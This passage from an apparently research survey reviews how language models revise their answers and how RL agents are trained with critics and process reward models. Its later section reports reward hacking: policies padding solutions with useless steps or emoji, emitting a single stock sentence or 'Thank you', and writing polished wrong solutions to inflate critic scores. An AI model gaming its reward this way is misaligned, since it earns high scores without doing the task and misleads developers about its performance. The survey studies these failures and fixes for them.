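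| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6.7% → 96.2% | 51.3% → 82.3% | 96.9% → 99.8% | 92.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.5% → 79.4% | 33.3% → 50.8% | 71.3% → 97.3% | 75.8% |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 2.9% → 43.0% | 47.3% → 65.4% | 91.9% → 98.5% | 69.0% |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.8% → 30.0% | 24.6% → 40.2% | 75.0% → 97.9% | 56.0% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.2% → 1.5% | 22.7% → 24.2% | 26.0% → 26.5% | 17.4% |

GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 almost always missed the exact length at first, but after four revisions both had corrected more than 90% of the texts. This shows that at least some language models can use feedback. Results varied very widely across models, however, and neither size nor age explains the variation. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, did better on average than Qwen3.7 Plus from 2026.

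A model might do well only because its first drafts are easier to repair. To test this, the group gave different models the same first drafts for 240 exact-length tasks. The rows show which model wrote the draft, and the columns show which model revised it.

| First draft by | Llama 3.1 8B revises | Qwen3 14B revises | Gemma 2 9B revises | GLM-4 9B revises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.2% | 17.1% | 33.8% | 12.9% |
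| Qwen3 14B | 84.6% | 15.8% | n/a | n/a |
| Gemma 2 9B | 81.2% | n/a | 25.4% | n/a |
| GLM-4 9B | 85.4% | n/a | n/a | 8.3% |

Llama led by 42 to 77 points when the draft, task and number of revisions were the same, so its advantage must come from how the models revise. A separate test of single revisions shows part of the difference. When the program asked for a longer or shorter text, Llama 3.1 8B changed the length in the right direction 90% of the time. Qwen3 8B did so 47% of the time and left the word count unchanged in half the cases.

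The weaker models may have been at a disadvantage because the group switched off thinking where it could on the models it ran itself, including the smaller Qwen3 models. Counting words is hard without working through them, so the experiment doesn't show how well those models would revise if they could reason first.

Most runs that never met the requirements contained an exact copy of an earlier failed draft. This was true of 85% of exact-length failures, 79% of lexical failures and 90% of compositional failures. The last three drafts were identical in about half of the exact-length and lexical failures and in 71% of the compositional ones. Models that repeated themselves in the first four revisions were also much less likely to succeed in the next four, even after adjusting for how far the draft was from its target.

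More rounds of revision seldom helped. When the group continued 144 failed runs to as many as 32 revisions, only 12 succeeded, ten of them with Llama 3.1 8B, and 19 ran out of room in the model's context window.

Deleting the earlier drafts and feedback sometimes stopped the model from repeating itself. On selected exact-length runs that had begun to repeat, it raised the share whose next draft was new by 42 percentage points for Llama and 49 for GLM-4. The final success rate rose much less, from 10.8% to 21.7% for Llama and from 3.3% to 8.3% for GLM-4. On the other tasks, deleting the history sometimes increased repetition. A scaffold can easily detect an identical draft, but starting over won't reliably solve the task.

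These texts needed only local edits, and the program could describe every fault completely. A competition problem may instead require an idea that the solver doesn't have. With the empty list, nobody has told the booking agent that anything is wrong. Jiang, Liu and colleagues make no claims about incomplete feedback or changing environments.

### Training a model to revise

In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) found that fine-tuning a model on examples of successful correction mostly fails to teach it to correct itself, and they proposed an alternative called SCoRe. The model answers a problem, is told that there might be an error, and answers again without feedback on whether its first answer was right. The results below are for Gemini 1.5 Flash on 500 problems from MATH.

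| Training | First answer | Second answer | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| The model's successful corrections | 55.4% | 41.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| The same, plus correct answers kept correct | 53.6% | 54.0% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Wrong answers paired with correct ones | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| The same, plus correct answers kept correct | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |
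| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

Fine-tuning on recorded corrections fell short for two reasons, the first of which was distribution shift. The recorded mistakes came from the original model, but fine-tuning changes the mistakes a model makes. During training on paired answers, the model got better at correcting a fixed set of first answers but worse at correcting the answers it produced itself.

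The second reason was that the model learned to change very little. With correct answers added to the pairs, its accuracy was the same on both attempts and no answer changed between right and wrong. Ordinary reinforcement learning led to a similar result. A model can earn a high reward either by improving its second answer or by giving its best answer first and keeping it, and the reward does not favour the first strategy.

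SCoRe therefore trains in two stages, using only answers that the model itself produces. The first stage rewards a correct second answer but penalises changes in how the model writes its first one,

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}\big[r_2-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x))\big],$$

where $r_2$ is 1 if the second answer is correct and 0 otherwise, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. The model can then improve only by learning to revise. The second stage rewards both answers and replaces the second reward by

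$$r_2+\alpha\,(r_2-r_1).$$

With $\alpha=2$, for example, the reward for the second answer is 3 if it corrects a wrong answer, 1 if it keeps a right one, and $-2$ if it replaces a right one with a wrong one. In principle, a model could get more reward by answering wrongly first and then correcting itself, since the rewards for the two answers would total 3, compared with 2 for being right both times. There is no sign of this on MATH, where first answers also improved.

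SCoRe mainly taught the model to leave correct answers alone. Before training, accuracy fell by 11.2 points from the first answer to the second. After training, it rose by 4.4 points, so most of the improvement came from eliminating the original loss. The share of wrong first answers that the model corrected rose only from about 10% to 14.5%. Both training stages contributed, since the gain between answers fell to 2.2 points without the first stage and to 2.6 without the second stage's bonus.

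In the same study, Kumar and colleagues used SCoRe to train Gemini 1.0 Pro on MBPP, a collection of short Python problems, and tested it on HumanEval. Revision raised the trained model's accuracy from 52.4% to 64.6%, and the original model's from 53.7% to 56.7%. The model trained on paired answers lost 1.8 points when it revised, even though it was almost as good as the SCoRe model at repairing a fixed set of faulty programs written by another model. The HumanEval problems were new, but the shift was small because both benchmarks ask for short Python programs.

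Later experiments provide only indirect evidence about unfamiliar tasks. Tsui found that fine-tuning on 5,306 examples of error correction reduced the blind spot by 76%, but the test only measured whether models noticed inserted errors. In the text-editing experiments, broader instruction training raised the share of edits in the right direction from 31% to 90% for Llama 3.1 8B, but only from 39% to 47% for Qwen3 8B. The agents in the Beijing sandbox learned to handle redirected tools and impossible tasks when their training included similar problems. These results make it plausible that a model can learn to correct new examples of a familiar kind of mistake. They give much less reason to expect that a model trained to revise mathematics or short programs would respond correctly when a flight search starts returning empty lists.

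## Training agents with learned rewards and critics

SCoRe and the Beijing sandbox took their training rewards from known answers and fixed rules. For tasks without known answers, developers can train agents on a critic's scores instead. This training itself creates a distribution shift, because each update moves the policy towards whatever the critic scores highly. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, point out that the reward model then has to extrapolate to states further and further from its training data.

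### Retraining the critic as the agent changes

Choudhury deals with this shift by training the policy and the critic in turns. Each round of the 2025 method has three steps:

1. The current policy plays about 10,000 games, and the software calculates the value targets described earlier from their outcomes.
2. The critic learns to predict these targets.
3. The policy proposes alternative actions, the critic ranks them, and training makes the preferred ones more likely.

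The last step aims to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[Q_\phi(s,a)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi_{i-1}(\cdot\mid s)\big),$$

where $Q_\phi$ is the critic's score, $\pi_{i-1}$ is the policy from the previous round and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. The penalty keeps the new policy close to the one whose games trained the critic. The new policy then plays another 10,000 games, and the cycle repeats.

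Both models were Llama 3.2 3B. The test used 134 ALFWorld games in rooms the agent had not seen, but with the same six kinds of chore as in training. The agent's success rate rose from 64.9% before the first round to 73.9%, 85.8% and 88.1% after the three rounds. When the critic also chose among 16 candidate actions at each turn, the final agent reached 91.0%. The third round added only three successes, but the overall improvement is far too large to be due to chance.

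Choudhury compared the method with prompted models and with imitation of an expert, but not with reinforcement learning on the game outcomes alone. The results therefore show that an agent can learn well from a critic's scores, but not whether it would have learned as well from the outcomes alone.

One run shows clear over-optimisation. Success fell from 82% to 70% after 400 training steps, while the critic's average score kept rising. Choudhury tried training several critics on different parts of the data, but all their scores rose too. The problem was visible only in the true success rate, which a simulated game supplies automatically but a live booking service may not.

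A critic can rank only the actions that the policy tries, so exploration matters too. The first round took more than 500 training steps to reach 73.9%. With the same critic, success peaked at 82% when half of the training states came from an expert's games. It peaked at 84% when the prompt told the agent to try different strategies. (Choudhury removed that instruction from the text used for training, so the agent didn't come to depend on it.)

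Another variant needs no outcome labels. Its critic learns to tell an expert's actions from the policy's own, and the policy then learns from the critic. After two rounds, the policy succeeded in 86.6% of the unseen games, compared with 63.4% for an agent that imitated demonstrations from the same expert. Choudhury attributes the difference to practice in the environment, which teaches an agent to correct its mistakes, whereas an agent that only imitates has trouble recovering once it leaves the expert's path.

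### A critic that helps the agent explore

Gao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *ProCeedRL*, use a critic to improve the agent's attempts during training and base the reward on the final outcome. They are concerned that one error can lead to another. For example, a vague search returns irrelevant pages, which mislead the agent's next reasoning step and make the next search worse. Sampling more attempts from the same policy may repeat the pattern.

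After each action, the critic reads the history and the new observation, gives a score from 0 to 10 and writes a comment. If the score is 3 or lower, the software rewinds the environment, and a model uses the comment to write a better action. Only four of the eight attempts in each group get this help. The reward depends only on the outcome, so the policy can't earn it through high scores from the critic. A bad critic can still waste attempts or steer the agent towards poor actions. To limit the damage, training ignores rewritten actions in failed attempts.

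On ALFWorld, each Qwen3 model acted as its own critic during training. The table shows success rates averaged over three runs, with no critic used at test time. The comparison with ordinary reinforcement learning accounted for the critic's extra computation.

| Training | 1.7B, familiar games | 1.7B, unseen games | 8B, familiar games | 8B, unseen games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.1% | 12.7% | 44.2% | 47.1% |
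| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 18.7% | 24.1% | 45.2% | 53.2% |
| Reinforcement learning with the critic's help | 20.4% | 23.3% | 51.4% | 55.2% |
| Supervised, successful runs without interventions | n/a | n/a | 47.4% | 50.3% |
| Supervised, successful runs with the critic's help | n/a | n/a | 57.1% | 59.0% |

On unseen games, the critic made little difference to reinforcement learning. It raised the larger model's score by 2 points and lowered the smaller model's by almost 1, and both differences could be due to chance. The supervised version did better, which suggests that the critic produced useful examples.

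The evidence from web search is stronger. The 8B agent was trained on 4,000 HotPotQA questions and tested on five other question sets. On all five, it scored 3 to 6 points higher than with ordinary reinforcement learning. The critic was a much larger DeepSeek model, so some of the gain may come from that model's knowledge. But fine-tuning on the larger model's successful runs gave lower scores on four of the five sets, so copying that model doesn't explain the whole gain.

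The search agent performed worse when the software rewound about twice as many steps. It fell below ordinary reinforcement learning on three datasets and roughly matched it on the other two. Replacing the agent's actions improved poor ones but sometimes made adequate ones worse.

Training also gave agents only part of the critic's benefit. The untrained 8B model succeeded in 69.2% of the unseen ALFWorld games when it acted as its own critic and could undo actions, 10 percentage points more than the best trained agent on its own. Using the critic took about 2.5 times as much generated text, and it depended on undoing actions, which a booking agent often can't do.

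### Value models and group averages

The traditional method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), uses the kind of value model described earlier to determine whether an outcome was better than expected. Group-relative training replaces this model with the average reward of several attempts at the same task, usually with the formula that Polezhaev and colleagues applied to a critic's comments. Since an agent's reward often comes only at the end of a run, researchers can apply the method to agents directly, as *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) does.

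Comparing attempts within a group avoids errors from a value model, but it gives every step in an attempt the same credit, including mistakes that the agent later corrected. If all the attempts succeed or all of them fail, the group provides no training signal. A value model could do better by detecting where the chance of success changed.

Value models have been poor at estimating the chance of success during long reasoning. *VinePPO* (2024) found that one value model's accuracy rose to only about 65%, compared with 70% to 90% for Monte Carlo estimates, and that its ranking of possible next steps stayed close to random for most of training. Its errors grew as the reasoning went on, probably because later steps are more varied. When a value model predicts that the chance of success fell but it actually rose, training can favour the worse of two steps, a problem that *TPPO* (2026) examines.

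Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, trace part of the problem to the training target. The same final outcome $R$, either 0 or 1, serves as the target at all $T$ positions in an attempt. If $v_t$ is the prediction at position $t$ and $\bar v$ is the average prediction, the loss is

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}(v_t-R)^2=(\bar v-R)^2+\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}(v_t-\bar v)^2.$$

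The last term penalises any variation within the attempt, even if the true chance of success changed. With unlimited data, successes and failures from the same state would average out and the true values would still give the smallest loss, but with limited data the predictions tend to become too flat. Neighbouring positions also share almost all their text, so training on them changes the model in nearly the same way.

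The remedy is to apply the loss at only a few well-spaced positions, usually 30%, 60% and 90% of the way through. All models in the table were trained on mathematics with checked answers. The last column covers other subjects, such as science questions and logic puzzles.

| Model and method | Mathematics | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, ordinary value model | 37.6% | 52.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, group average | 39.3% | 56.4% |
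| Qwen3-4B, value model with few positions | 45.6% | 59.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, ordinary value model | 48.5% | 64.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, group average | 47.9% | 64.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, value model with few positions | 50.5% | 66.4% |

The improved value model did best in every comparison, including on subjects absent from training, though its advantage was much smaller for the larger model. Where the positions are placed matters as well as how many there are. With three chosen at random, the 4B model scored 36.6% on mathematics, slightly below the ordinary value model. None of these tests involved tools, so they don't show whether the improved value model would help an agent whose observations can change unexpectedly.

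### How policies exploit process rewards

A process reward model can also give each step its own credit. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) reports that the developers of DeepSeek-R1, an influential reasoning model released in January 2025, described process reward models as an unsuccessful attempt. The paper cites the DeepSeek-R1 work among its sources for the risk of reward hacking, in which the policy raises its score without doing the task better.

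How training combines the step scores partly determines what the policy learns to exploit. Suppose a correct solution has five steps that each score 0.9. If training adds the scores, the solution gets 4.5, and adding twenty harmless but useless steps that score 0.5 each would raise that to 14.5. If training instead uses the lowest step score, the same padding lowers the solution's score from 0.9 to 0.5, but an attempt consisting of a single empty remark that scores 0.95 would outscore the unpadded solution.

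Both kinds of exploitation occur in experiments. In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024), Gao, Xu and colleagues trained Qwen2-1.5B on mathematics. A reward for correct answers raised its accuracy on MATH from 24.9% to 30.6%. Adding process scores to this reward cut accuracy to 11.2% after one pass through the data. The model had learned to add many short steps that contributed nothing, some of them eventually just single words or emoji. *Process Supervision-Guided Policy Optimization for Code Generation* (2024) describes the same behavior in programming, where the policy added unnecessary lines and comments.

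Gao, Xu and colleagues tested two fixes. One subtracts a threshold from every step score and caps the result at zero, so no step can earn a positive reward. The other rewards each step with its own score minus the next step's score. The intermediate scores then cancel, and the total equals the first step's score regardless of the solution's length. Together, the fixes raised accuracy to 31.4%, less than a percentage point above using the checker alone, but most of the six models in the study made similar small gains. Adding an outcome reward model to the checker made no difference, presumably because the model only estimated what the checker had already determined.

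*Reward Under Attack* trained a Qwen2.5-1.5B policy on AIME 2024 problems with process scores as the only reward. With Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, which scored an attempt by its worst step, the reward reached its maximum within 100 training steps while accuracy fell to zero. The policy wrote only "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step" and stopped. With a critic from Skywork, which scored an attempt by its last step, the policy wrote elaborate wrong solutions. Its average reward rose above 0.8, but its accuracy never exceeded about 4%.

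For the Skywork critic, the researchers then reworded the trained policy's solutions to new problems without changing the mathematics. The average score, which had risen from 0.246 to 0.641 with training, fell to 0.472. About 43% of the gain ($0.169/0.395$) had therefore come from wording. Rewording had barely changed the scores in the offline tests of similar critics, so training exposed a weakness that those tests had missed. However, the setting was extreme, because a model this small can solve almost none of these problems and so had few chances to be rewarded for correct solutions.

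Cheng, Qiao and colleagues compared the two ways of combining scores. Training on the sum collapsed after 25 training steps, as the model learned to describe a plan without solving the problem. Training on an approximation of the minimum lasted until step 270, when the model began to reply with phrases such as "Thank you" or nothing. Fixing one weakness can also expose another, as in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026), where changing the training labels stopped a policy from giving trivial answers, but the policy then put its whole solution into one long step.

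Tying the process score to a checked outcome appears more promising. *PAPO* (2026) reports that a policy trained on process scores alone answered hard problems with a memorised, well-written solution to an easy one. It therefore compares process scores only among correct answers. Liu and colleagues list a similar method for code, which counts the process score only if the program passes its tests. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to coding agents. The policy compares its own runs only when they share a task and a test result, and the resulting bonus is too small to raise a failed run's reward above a successful one's. This improved results on SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench-Live for agents based on Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B. These methods all need a checker during training, so they don't help with tasks that have none.

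### Learned and checked rewards under equal conditions

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, notes that a checker program always gives the same answer the same score and can't be swayed by flattery. Direct comparisons favor checkers less clearly. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues trained three models on the same 8,000 mathematics problems with different rewards. The model trained with both rewards used known answers for only a tenth of the problems. The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics tests.

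| Model | Untrained | Checked answers | Process scores | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 43.8% | 45.6% | 47.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5% | 48.3% | 49.3% | 53.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5% | 40.6% | 40.3% | 43.3% |

Training with process scores alone worked about as well as training with checked answers alone, and combining them worked best. But each figure comes from the best version saved during training, so the figures don't show the later collapse with process scores alone. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, using both rewards scored 5 points higher than using checked answers alone, but the advantage falls to less than 1 point when a single 40-problem test is excluded.

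Checkers have weaknesses too. In another of these runs, which combined both rewards, the model began producing long, repetitive texts that still ended with the right answer. The checker accepted these texts because it tested only the answer, and training collapsed within five updates.

Few studies compare learned and checked rewards under the same conditions. Shum and colleagues made the clearest comparison in 2025, when they trained the same Qwen3-30B coding agent with different rewards. With the combined reward, a run that passes its tests earns 1 plus the critic's score, which lies between 0 and 1. A run that fails earns only the critic's score, so it can never earn more than a successful one. An unfinished run loses half a point.

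On SWE-bench Verified, the agent solved 54.8% of issues after training with rewards from both tests and the critic, and 51.8% after training with tests alone. Training with the critic alone led to faster progress at first but weaker results later. Four other benchmarks tested the agents on different tasks, including issues in other programming languages and command-line work.

| Reward during training | SWE-bench Live | SWE-bench Multilingual | Multi-SWE-bench Mini | Terminal-Bench |
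|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests only | 20.0% | 33.3% | 18.5% | 30.0% |
| Critic only | 20.4% | 33.0% | 18.8% | 31.3% |
| Tests and critic | 22.4% | 35.7% | 20.0% | 32.5% |
| Poorly calibrated critic | 12.0% | 21.0% | 10.0% | 15.0% |

Tests alone and the critic alone led to almost the same results. Using both added between 1.5 and 3 points over tests alone on all five benchmarks. Any one of these gains could be chance, but their consistency suggests a small real benefit. The tests were also imperfect, since automated systems assembled much of the training data without checking their quality. A critic might add less where the checker is more accurate.

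The quality of the critic made a much larger difference than the choice between a critic and tests. In an early experiment by Shum and colleagues, two critics improved best-of-N selection by nearly the same amount, 4.7 and 4.5 points, but training was stable with one and collapsed with the other. The critic whose training collapsed had an AUROC 0.095 lower, and its scores were about three times further from the true success rates. Best-of-N selection did not reveal this weakness because it depends only on ranking a good attempt first, whereas training uses the score of every attempt.
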